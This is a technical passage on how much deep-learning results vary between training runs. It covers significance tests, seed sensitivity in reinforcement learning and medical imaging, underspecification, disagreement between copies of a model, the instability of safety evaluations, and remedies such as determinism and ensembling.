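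Using too few runs also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With one run of each method and a known standard deviation of 0.2 points, only a gap of at least 0.55 points is significant. If A is truly better by 0.2 points, any significant result in its favour is at least 2.75 times the true gain.

### Pairing the runs

The formula assumes that the runs of A have nothing in common with the runs of B. If each run of A shares something with a run of B, such as the same data split, the researcher can analyse the differences within pairs. With r as the correlation between paired scores, the variance of one difference is

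variance of difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the two methods. If both spreads are 0.2 points and r is zero, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.28 points, as before. If r is 0.5, it falls to 0.2, and detecting a 0.2-point difference takes 11 pairs instead of 21. If r is 0.9, the formula gives only 3 pairs, though with so few it is again too optimistic.

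Pairing helps most when the shared element affects both methods in the same way. An easy test set raises both scores, so the effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend training and testing both methods on the same random splits.

Sharing only the training seed probably helps much less. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of one weight produces nearly the full spread, and two different methods differ by far more than one bit from the first step. Their runs should therefore diverge almost completely even with the same seed, making r close to zero. Bouthillier and colleagues say that pairing initial weights makes little sense for different architectures, but advise pairing when in doubt because it does no harm. With few runs, however, pairing slightly raises the threshold for significance in a t-test. The average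 difference must be 2.78 standard errors from zero with five pairs, compared with 2.31 for five unpaired runs of each method.

### Tests for one run and for ten

Researchers worried about these problems before deep learning became common. Dietterich compared five statistical tests by how often they found a difference between two learning algorithms with the same average error. He made the case deliberately hard by simulating algorithms that each did well on a different half of the possible examples and badly on the other. A test set with slightly more examples from one half therefore favoured one algorithm.

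Two widely used tests often failed, and Dietterich concluded that researchers should never use either. One treated the two error rates as independent, although both came from the same test examples. The other applied a t-test to the results of repeated random splits, although the splits reused the same data. A t-test on ten-fold cross-validation results was the best at finding real differences but gave somewhat too many false positives.

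For algorithms that a researcher can run only once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong. If a is the number that only A gets wrong and b the number that only B gets wrong, the test statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test examples, A alone gets 40 wrong and B alone gets 60 wrong. A leads by two points, but the statistic is 19²/100, or 3.61, which is not quite significant.

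Dietterich warned that McNemar's test does not measure the variation from the choice of training set or from the algorithm's random numbers, so researchers should use it only when they believe both are small. Jordan's later work on independent errors shows when the algorithm's randomness is not a problem for the test. If image i has error rate eᵢ across runs of one recipe, two of those runs are expected to differ in correctness on Σ 2eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) images. When errors are independent, this sum is also the variance of the difference between the two runs' error counts. McNemar's test therefore allows for nearly all the seed-to-seed variation in a well-converged image classifier. It misses genuine variation between runs, which is small for those networks but large for some fine-tuned language models.

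For algorithms that a researcher can run ten times, Dietterich recommended a new test called 5×2 cross-validation. The researcher randomly splits the data in half, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other, and does this five times. The test divides one of the ten differences in error by the square root of the average variance from the five splits. It uses a single difference because the mean difference across folds was sometimes a very poor estimate. A drawback is that each algorithm trains on only half the data. Nadeau and Bengio later proposed two other ways to estimate the variance, because most tests in use did not account for the effect of the choice of training set.

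### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning made the problem more visible because its runs often differ greatly. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave a p-value of 0.0016.

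Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that this can happen but not how often. At the time, though, some researchers averaged fewer than five runs or selected the best few from a larger number, which Henderson and colleagues criticised as potentially misleading.

Even averages of five runs were imprecise. On HalfCheetah, the algorithms ACKTR and PPO averaged 3,888 and 3,043 points, with 95% confidence intervals of 2,288 to 5,131 and 1,920 to 4,165 respectively, so it was unclear which was better. Scores also depended on the code. Three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task with the same network sizes. A difference in scores between two methods can therefore come partly from how they were implemented.

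The problem persists in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must obey safety limits, which cites Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on how sensitive reinforcement-learning results are to the number of seeds. Its developers ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so their ranking was unclear. The relative width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. After that, each extra seed took as much compute as the first but usually narrowed the interval only slightly. With ten seeds, the width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still 30% on the hardest, so the number of seeds needed depends on the task.

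### When a repeat changed the verdict

Several recent studies have repeated training and found that an apparent winner did not stay ahead. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained published systems for detecting cancer in scans. They trained each system, an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks, seven or ten times on the same data. The best and worst runs differed in AUROC by 1.7 points for lung cancer, 2.3 for prostate cancer and 3.8 for pancreatic cancer.

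They then compared the retrained copies with each other using the paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the test patients and recalculates the difference between two systems. Because the copies came from the same method, about 5% of the comparisons should have been significant at the 5% level, but 26 of 174 (15%) were. These comparisons involved only 24 ensembles, so they are not independent, but a larger set of comparisons between individual networks gave 16%. The test accounts for the choice of patients but not for retraining, so it can find a real difference between two trained systems even when both were trained with the same method.

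A permutation test, which shuffles the method labels among whole runs, avoids this error. In 30,000 simulated comparisons between equal methods with ten runs each, it gave a p-value below 0.05 in 4.7% of cases. With only three runs of each method, however, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, because six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways.

Bosma and colleagues also asked whether the winner of PI-CAI, an international competition to detect prostate cancer on MRI scans, would win again if every team retrained its system. The top three scores were 0.757, 0.752 and 0.752. The researchers' own system for the task had a spread of 0.013 between runs. In simulations that gave every entry this spread, the winner came first again 38% of the time. The simulations treat each published score as that method's true average. The winner's score is probably too high, for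 the reasons given in the previous section, so its real chance of winning again may be even lower, unless the leading systems vary less between runs than the one the researchers retrained.

Noise is especially likely to change which method scores best when the methods are similar. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one sparse autoencoder design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. On nine of the metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

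If the four variants were equally good, three seeds would produce three different winners with probability 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%. Only seven of the 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Among the other 27, noise alone would produce about ten cases of three different winners, close to the nine that Chanin found. Rankings agreed much more across metrics when the autoencoders had very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants.

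The measured effect of fine-tuning can change sign from one seed to the next. One method that Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied in *Phantom Gains* has a language model answer each problem several times, then trains it on the solutions that agree with the majority. Across three training seeds, accuracy on a set of 175 mathematics problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. On 60 problems from AIME, the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7. A researcher who ran only the first seed would have reported a gain on both tests.

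Randomness in the model's answers is too small to explain the swings on AIME. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem, and the untrained model scored between 17.5% and 18.0% in repeated tests. Other methods gave steadier results. Training only on answers known to be correct raised accuracy on the 175 problems by 5.6 to 6.9 points on every seed, and training on the answers of a stronger model raised AIME accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points. Xu and colleagues recommend training with at least three seeds and testing on the same problems.

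### When one run is enough

The stronger model's gain would have been clear from any one of its three runs. One run is enough to see a gain whenever the difference between methods is many times the spread between runs, as it was for most of Huang's architectures.

Some measures vary very little between runs. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) trained small language models for 2, 5 or 10 minutes, with three runs each. The loss on held-out text averaged 1.285, 1.153 and 1.092, with spreads of 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.0002. The gain from five to ten minutes was more than 200 times the spread at either length. In a further 90 runs, training time and settings accounted for most of the variance, and the seed for little of it. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, but even if the true spread were ten times larger, the gain would still be more than 20 times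 the spread.

The question may also be about one trained network. Bosma and colleagues point out that a hospital cares how well the system it will use performs, not how stable the training method is. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not apply to models whose training the user cannot control, such as those bought through an online service. In both cases the remaining uncertainty comes from the test examples, so McNemar's test or the paired bootstrap is suitable.

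Computing time is the hardest constraint. Bosma and colleagues trained five-network ensembles for prostate and pancreatic cancer, and each ensemble took about 180 hours on a graphics processor. Ten runs of each of two methods would have taken 3,600 hours, nearly all of their budget for the study. They also question whether the extra rigour always justifies the environmental impact. For Yamaguchi and colleagues' language model with 3 billion parameters, 21 runs with the warm-up and 21 without would occupy 16 processors for about four months.

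A researcher with a small budget can use a factorial design, which runs every combination of several changes so that each run counts towards several comparisons. Three changes, each either on or off, give eight combinations. Running each combination once gives four runs with each change and four without it. Testing the changes separately with four runs on each side would take 16 runs, even with a shared baseline. The saving depends on the changes not interfering with one another. If one change helps only when another is absent, its average effect over the eight runs can hide that.

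## What equal accuracy hides

Two networks with the same test accuracy can agree on every example or disagree on many. Someone who has only one of the networks cannot tell which answers would have changed with another seed.

Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. If they make the same 100 mistakes, their disagreement is 0%. If their mistakes fall on entirely different images, one is right and the other wrong on 200 images, so their disagreement is 20%. Between these extremes, it depends on how many mistakes they share:

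disagreement = 2 × (error − share both get wrong) + share both get wrong in different ways

With two categories, the last term is zero because there is only one possible wrong answer. If the networks share 50 of their 100 mistakes, they disagree on 10% of the images. If each network's mistakes fell on random images, the networks would share about ten and disagree on 18%.

### Two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong

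Runs of one recipe often fall near the middle of this range, as Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks did. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that error and disagreement nearly match when each network has its own training set. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement was also close to error when networks trained on the same images with different seeds, though they had expected it to be much lower. This held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. The match was looser, but still visible, when the networks had only 2,000 training images and got about half the test images wrong.

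Developers can estimate error without labels by training a network twice, running both trained networks on new images and counting the images they classify differently. A single pair of networks usually gave a good estimate, which also reflected small changes in error caused by settings such as the network's width.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement between runs matched error only over the whole test set. Many images had more disagreement than error, and many had less. This is evidence against the explanation that every run gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. With ten categories, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time and two guesses differ 90% of the time, so under that explanation error and disagreement would match on every image. Class-wise calibration, described earlier, would produce a match over the whole test set.

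### Where the match fails

The match is far from exact in some standard settings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) measured disagreement between image classifiers on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) measured it between copies of BERT that judge whether one sentence implies another, a task called MNLI. BiT, in the table, is a large image classifier pretrained on 300 million images.

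| Source | Network and test data | Error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1 | 16.0 |
| D'Amour and colleagues | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1 | 50.9 |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BiT, ImageNet | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0 | 25.3 |
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | about 16 | 6.9 |

In all these cases, a developer who used disagreement between runs to estimate error would have underestimated it, because the runs share too many mistakes. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies got the same 526 of 9,815 MNLI examples (5.4%) wrong. With a calibrated recipe, almost every example would be answered correctly by at least one run. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the 526 may have wrong labels.

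Disagreement between runs is about two thirds of the error for the ResNet-50s, which started from random weights, and about half for BiT and BERT, whose runs all started from the same pretrained weights. Starting from the same weights may therefore lead runs to make the same mistakes. But Jiang and colleagues found that when the test data differed from the training data, disagreement was often closer to test error for pretrained networks than for randomly initialised ones.

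They tested this on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The pretrained networks' disagreement roughly matched their error for most pairs of styles. It did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

A developer cannot easily tell in advance which case applies. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that they were less well calibrated on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories. Checking calibration requires labels, and a developer who has those labels could measure the error directly.

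### Data unlike the training set

Two networks can disagree without one being better than the other. Jordan found that different runs had almost the same true accuracy on test images like the training images, but not under distribution shift, when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet-trained copies of an 18-layer ResNet on five sets of images and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on each.

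| Test images | Genuine variation (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other depictions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

The genuine variation on sketches is more than seven times that on the standard images. Accuracy on the standard images explains less than 1% of the variance in sketch accuracy, so it is almost no help in finding the networks that are good at sketches. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were noticeably correlated with each other (R² = 0.14), probably because both contain many sketch-like images.

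Linear models show one way this can happen. Training does not change a linear model's weights in directions missing from the training examples, so those weights keep their random starting values. A new photograph has little in those directions, but a sketch may have much more, and the model's answer then depends on the seed. Jordan says the cause in neural networks is unknown, but that the results fit a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who found a similar dependence on the starting weights in logistic regression.

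A spread of 0.257 points is still modest. Two random runs would usually differ by less than half a point on sketches.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed far more. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples.

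They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on ordinary text, but "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". A copy that always takes the shortcut scores 0% on such pairs, and random guessing scores 50%. The table shows accuracy on the five types of pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, with examples in the style of HANS.

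| First sentence | Does not imply | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot | The pilot thanked the nurse | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The guide near the pilot called the nurses | The nurses called the pilot | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The nurses called the pilot who the guide paid | The pilot called the guide | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The nurses called the pilot and the guide | The pilot called the guide | 12 | 45 | 72 |
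| The pilot was paid by the guide | The pilot paid the guide | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The spread on the swapped sentences was 17 points. Measurement noise alone could produce a spread that wide only if the test had eight examples or fewer, so the copies must differ in how they handle word order. The failure on the passive sentences was different, because all 100 copies got nearly all of them wrong.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that are equally good for MNLI, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the same 100 copies by whether low-loss paths connected their weights, and got almost the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the shortcut pairs. The copies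 that used grammar lay in a separate basin from those that used the shortcut.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on data like the training data. They argue that this is a major reason why networks with good test scores fail in use:

1. Developers train a network and test it on examples from a single source.
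2. Many different networks do about equally well on that source.
3. Those networks may rely on different features of the examples, so they can behave differently on other data.
4. Neither the training data nor the test favours one of them, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

A network that relies on the right features may therefore exist, and the procedure could still return a different one.

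They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. At first, the number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

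peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

This gives 23% for the 5-day illness and 58% for the 20-day illness, although both durations fit the early data equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives an example with small neural networks that judge sequences of parentheses. A model can learn to check that the parentheses are properly nested, as in "(())", or only that there are equal numbers of each kind. The sequence "())(" passes only the second check. On a test made of such sequences, a model that has learned nesting scores 100% and one that has learned counting scores 0%.

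Underspecification differs from failures in which relying on the wrong feature improves the test score. Winkler and colleagues (2019), for example, found that a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. If the training photographs contain such marks, the best-scoring network has to use them, so every run should fail on unmarked skin. With underspecification, only some runs fail, so D'Amour and colleagues look for variation between runs as well as a lower average.

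### A stress test with damaged photographs

Stress tests measure behaviour that the ordinary test misses. For one, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT from the same pretrained weights, changing the seed and the method for initialising the final layer. They tested all the networks on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which contains damaged versions of the 50,000 standard test images. The table shows the results at the most severe level of damage.

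| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | BiT accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

With 50,000 images, measurement noise cannot exceed 0.22 points, so the larger ImageNet-C spreads come almost entirely from real differences between the models. If the ResNet-50 scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. A developer could not have used standard accuracy to pick the best one, because its correlation with accuracy on each kind of damage was too weak to distinguish from zero.

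D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the variation was larger than it would be if mistakes were distributed randomly among the networks. It was no larger on the standard images, which agrees with Jordan's result, but it was larger on ObjectNet for both kinds of network.

The seed explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, and even the best of the 50 models probably scored only about 25%. On the BERT sentence pairs, by contrast, the seed made the difference between almost total failure and moderate success.

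The differences can also matter outside benchmarks. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these 287 images than on the 3,712 images in the standard test set. The difference in variation was statistically significant even after allowing for the smaller number of images (p = 0.007).

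In another test, the researchers pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The fine-tuned models' ratings all had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how strongly each fine-tuned model linked occupations to men or women. The correlation between those links and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the standard score was a poor guide to how much a model relied on gender stereotypes.

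### What this means for one patient

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025) studied how run-to-run variance affects individual patients. They trained 50 copies of each of four architectures on each of five kinds of medical image (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays). The models in each set of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer.

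The paper used McNemar's test to compare the first copy, whose step size had been tuned, with the other 49. According to its summary, 85% to 100% of the others were statistically indistinguishable from the first on the validation images. In the detailed results, that range holds for 17 of the 20 combinations, while the share was 84% in two others and 61% in one.

Two networks can differ in accuracy even when the difference is not statistically significant, especially if the validation set is small. The breast ultrasound set has 78 validation images. Even if every disagreement favoured the same network, the two would have to disagree on at least six images, a gap of 7.7 points, for the difference to be significant under McNemar's test.

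The copies were easier to tell apart on some of the test sets. For the retinal scans, 84% to 100% of the copies were indistinguishable from the first on 10,832 validation images, compared with only 41% to 63% on 1,000 test images. Differences are normally harder to detect with fewer images, so the copies probably differ more in how they handle the test images. The lowest error among the 50 copies was about 2% on the validation images and 6% to 12% on the test images, depending on the architecture. This suggests that the test images differ in kind from the validation images, in which case the result fits Jordan's.

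The share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. An image counts even if only one copy differs, so the share would grow with more copies. In the ultrasound case, two randomly chosen copies disagreed on 10.6% of the images, close to the copies' average error rate of 11.5%.

Suppose 30 of the 50 copies read a patient's ultrasound as cancer and 20 do not. Lockfisch and colleagues measure how stable such an answer is by the chance that two copies agree on it:

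agreement = (30 × 29 + 20 × 19) / (50 × 49) = 0.51

An even split would give 0.49, the lowest possible value for 50 copies and two answers. They rescale the measure so that an even split scores 0 and a unanimous answer scores 1, which gives this patient 0.04. The hospital uses only one copy, so whether the patient gets a cancer warning depends almost entirely on the seed. The system's accuracy, an average over all patients, does not show that another seed could easily have changed this patient's result.

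When all 50 copies agree on a patient, it does not matter which one is used, but their answer can still be wrong. On some of the chest X-rays, every copy was wrong. Retraining with another seed would not reveal such mistakes.

Replacing the model can also change which patients get unstable answers, even if accuracy stays the same. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger version of one architecture on chest X-rays, mean accuracy went from 83.0% to 82.8%, but the level of agreement changed for 13.4% of the samples.

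Whether this arbitrariness wrongs the patient is debated. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only if it violates some other right. Lockfisch and colleagues think this applies in medicine, because patients have a right to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. They did not measure how often a different answer would change a doctor's decision or a patient's health.

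### Safety after fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model for a task usually judge it by its score on that task. The task's examples may include no harmful requests, so the score may not measure how the model responds to them. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety benchmark results depend on trivial details of the procedure. They found surprising variation, even after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup. They conclude that this has serious implications for how researchers should report safety results so that others can compare them.

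Results also vary between runs when fine-tuning for safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes applied to Qwen3-8B, an open language model. At the same point in training, the share of harmless requests the model refused differed between seeds by up to 8.0 percentage points, and the share of harmful answers differed by up to 2.3 points. These are the largest gaps among 35 comparisons, so typical gaps were smaller, but two seeds cannot show the full spread.

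Some of this variation may come from the testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the same trained models, when retested, switched between refusing and complying on 5% to 12% of prompts even with greedy decoding. With more random sampling, they switched on 12% to 24%. The program that judged the answers caused some of these switches, including at least 9 of the 81 recorded for one model under greedy decoding.

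*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark and the judge. To find out how much of a difference between two fine-tuned copies comes from training, a developer would have to test each copy several times with the same prompts and judge.

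## Ways to make the spread smaller

A developer who wants more consistent results can try to reduce measurement noise, genuine variation or disagreement between runs. Noise and disagreement are related because the noise comes from images on which runs differ.

More test examples reduce the noise but not the genuine variation. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifier, the noise on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the genuine variation is 0.033. Four times as many images would halve the noise and cut the total spread from 0.149 points to 0.08. A million images would leave a spread of 0.036, nearly all of it genuine. A larger test set also reduces the error that all runs share. But someone has to label the extra images, and the networks stay the same, so they disagree as often as before.

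### Fixing the seed

The easiest way to get the same score every time is to reuse one random seed, but that score may not be representative. The average accuracy in Picard's main experiment was 90.02%. If a developer's seed gives 89.6%, every repeat also gives 89.6%. The spread is zero, but the score is about 0.4 points below the recipe's average, and repeating the run can't show this.

A fixed seed may not even make the run repeatable. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained a network called WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 16 times with the same seeds, data, software and graphics chip. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a gap of 2.9 points. They identify three causes:

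- Several processes prepare the training images in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, which changes the sample order.
- The first time the software needs an operation, it times several algorithms for it and keeps the fastest, which can differ between runs.
- The chip adds numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding errors.

Some of the 2.9 points may be measurement noise. Accuracy on one category, camels, ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. These percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, although CIFAR-100's standard test set has 100 camels. If Pham and colleagues tested on only about 21 images per category, or 2,100 in total, noise could cause a spread of up to 0.9 points. A range of 2.9 points over 16 runs corresponds to a spread of about 0.8. The experiment shows that software and hardware can change a network's answers, but not that they change its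 true accuracy by 2.9 points.

In the same study, 83.8% of 901 researchers and practitioners were unaware or unsure that software and hardware cause such variation.

### The price of exact repeatability

Developers can also remove the variation that comes from hardware. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times with every random choice fixed. On an ordinary processor, all five copies gave identical answers. On a graphics chip, two copies still disagreed on 3.7% of the test images, compared with about 8% when the seeds varied. Training on an ordinary processor is far too slow for most networks, so developers restrict the graphics chip to operations that always give the same result.

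Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured how much this slows training. They report an overhead of up to 746%, but they count ordinary training as 100%, so the slowest case took about 7.5 times as long as ordinary training. That case was a six-layer network with unusually large filters on the P100, a 2016 chip. The same network took 2.4 times as long on the newer V100 and twice as long on the T4. Ten widely used networks took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long, depending on the network and the chip. The slowdown comes from giving up the fastest routines, so it is worst for networks that rely on them most. Summers and Dinneen reported a slowdown of about 15% for the library they tested.

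Deterministic software does not reduce the variation between seeds. Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with deterministic software but different seeds, and the networks disagreed on 14.89% of images. With fixed seeds and ordinary software, they disagreed on 14.68%. The spread in accuracy was 0.10 points when the seeds varied, with or without deterministic software. They conclude that removing only some of the randomness achieves little.

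Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, but their results still depend on the order of the data. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten small networks on TPUs, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as a single batch. Mathematically, the order of the images within the batch should not matter, but it changed the rounding errors, and the networks made different predictions.

Deterministic software has become easier to use since then. PyTorch has a single switch that makes many operations deterministic, whereas an older setting covers only convolutions. As in 2020, the PyTorch documentation warns that deterministic operations are often slower. Its advice applies only within a single platform, device and software release, and upgrades can bring the randomness back. In a forum thread, *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reports that some models stopped being repeatable after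 an upgrade from version 2.8 to 2.12 unless the switch was on.

Large training runs can be repeated exactly on suitable hardware. In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained most of their language models, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters, deterministically on TPUs, so they could resume interrupted runs exactly where they had stopped. Repeatability also helps with finding bugs and auditing a model, but it does not change the spread between seeds.

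### Steadier training

More stable training reduces genuine variation. Training Jordan's classifier for 64 epochs instead of 4 cut this variation from 0.52 points to 0.033. For BERT, correcting the optimiser, raising the step size gradually and training for longer prevented nearly all the failed runs.

The step size also matters. Jordan tried 13 step sizes, and the largest one that added little genuine variation gave the highest accuracy. This suggests raising the step size until the measured spread exceeds the spread that independent errors would produce. That takes too many runs for most developers, because the total spread barely changes when genuine variation starts to grow. The rule is also a conjecture based on one network and one data set.

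The network's design can also reduce the spread. Zhuang and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using the average and spread of each batch. Batch normalisation cut the spread in accuracy from 0.86 points to 0.30. Noise from a test set of 10,000 images can account for a spread of at most 0.5 points, whatever the accuracy, so the larger spread must include genuine variation between the trained networks, while the smaller one could be entirely noise.

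Widening a network reduces disagreement. When Summers and Dinneen made every layer of their 14-layer ResNet eight times as wide, disagreement fell from 10.7% to 3.8% and the spread from 0.26 points to 0.13. The change also multiplied the number of weights by about 64. They caution that the wider networks may vary less simply because they are more accurate.

Several plausible remedies failed in Summers and Dinneen's tests. The spread changed little when they trained for anywhere from 50 to 2,000 epochs, lowered the step size, switched to a different optimiser or limited the size of the gradient. Averaging the weights from different moments of one run did not help either. These results are compatible with Jordan's, because Summers and Dinneen started from a recipe that already worked well and never tried a larger step size.

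### Averaging predictions

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.62, 0.45 and 0.58, and the rest to "dog". The second network alone would answer "dog". The average for "cat" is 0.55, so the ensemble answers "cat".

Averaging also makes the answer depend less on the seeds. Suppose the probability a network gives to "cat" varies between seeds along a bell curve, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A single network falls below 0.5, and answers "dog", 31% of the time. The average of four networks has half the standard deviation and answers "dog" 16% of the time, and the average of 25 does so 0.6% of the time. Two single networks would therefore disagree about this photograph 43% of the time, two ensembles of four 27%, and two ensembles of 25 1.2%.

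If the mean were 0.45 instead, larger ensembles would be wrong more consistently. Averaging reduces disagreement in both cases, but it raises accuracy only if the networks on average favour the right answer on most of the images they disagree on.

Training several networks multiplies the computation required, so Summers and Dinneen tested two remedies that add no training time. One is accelerated ensembling, which gets several networks from a single run. They divided the usual 500 epochs into five cycles. In each cycle, the step size started high and fell to zero, after which they saved a copy of the network. They averaged the predictions of the five copies.

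The other remedy is test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over altered copies of each test image. Experiments on CIFAR-10 used up to all 162 flipped and cropped versions of each image.

The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the most noise that the measured disagreement could produce, √(disagreement/(2n)), where n is the number of test images (10,000).

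| Method | Training cost | Predictions per image | Spread (points) | Disagreement (%) | Noise limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1× | 1 | 0.26 | 10.7 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble of 2 | 2× | 2 | 0.19 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5× | 5 | 0.12 | 4.1 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 20× | 20 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Accelerated ensemble | 1× | 5 | 0.19 | 6.1 | 0.17 |
| Flips and crops | 1× | 162 | 0.19 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
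| Accelerated ensemble with flips and crops | 1× | 810 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.15 |

The spread falls about as fast as the noise limit, which suggests that averaging narrows the spread mainly by reducing disagreement, which in turn reduces the noise. Ensembles of 20 networks still disagree with each other on one image in fifty.

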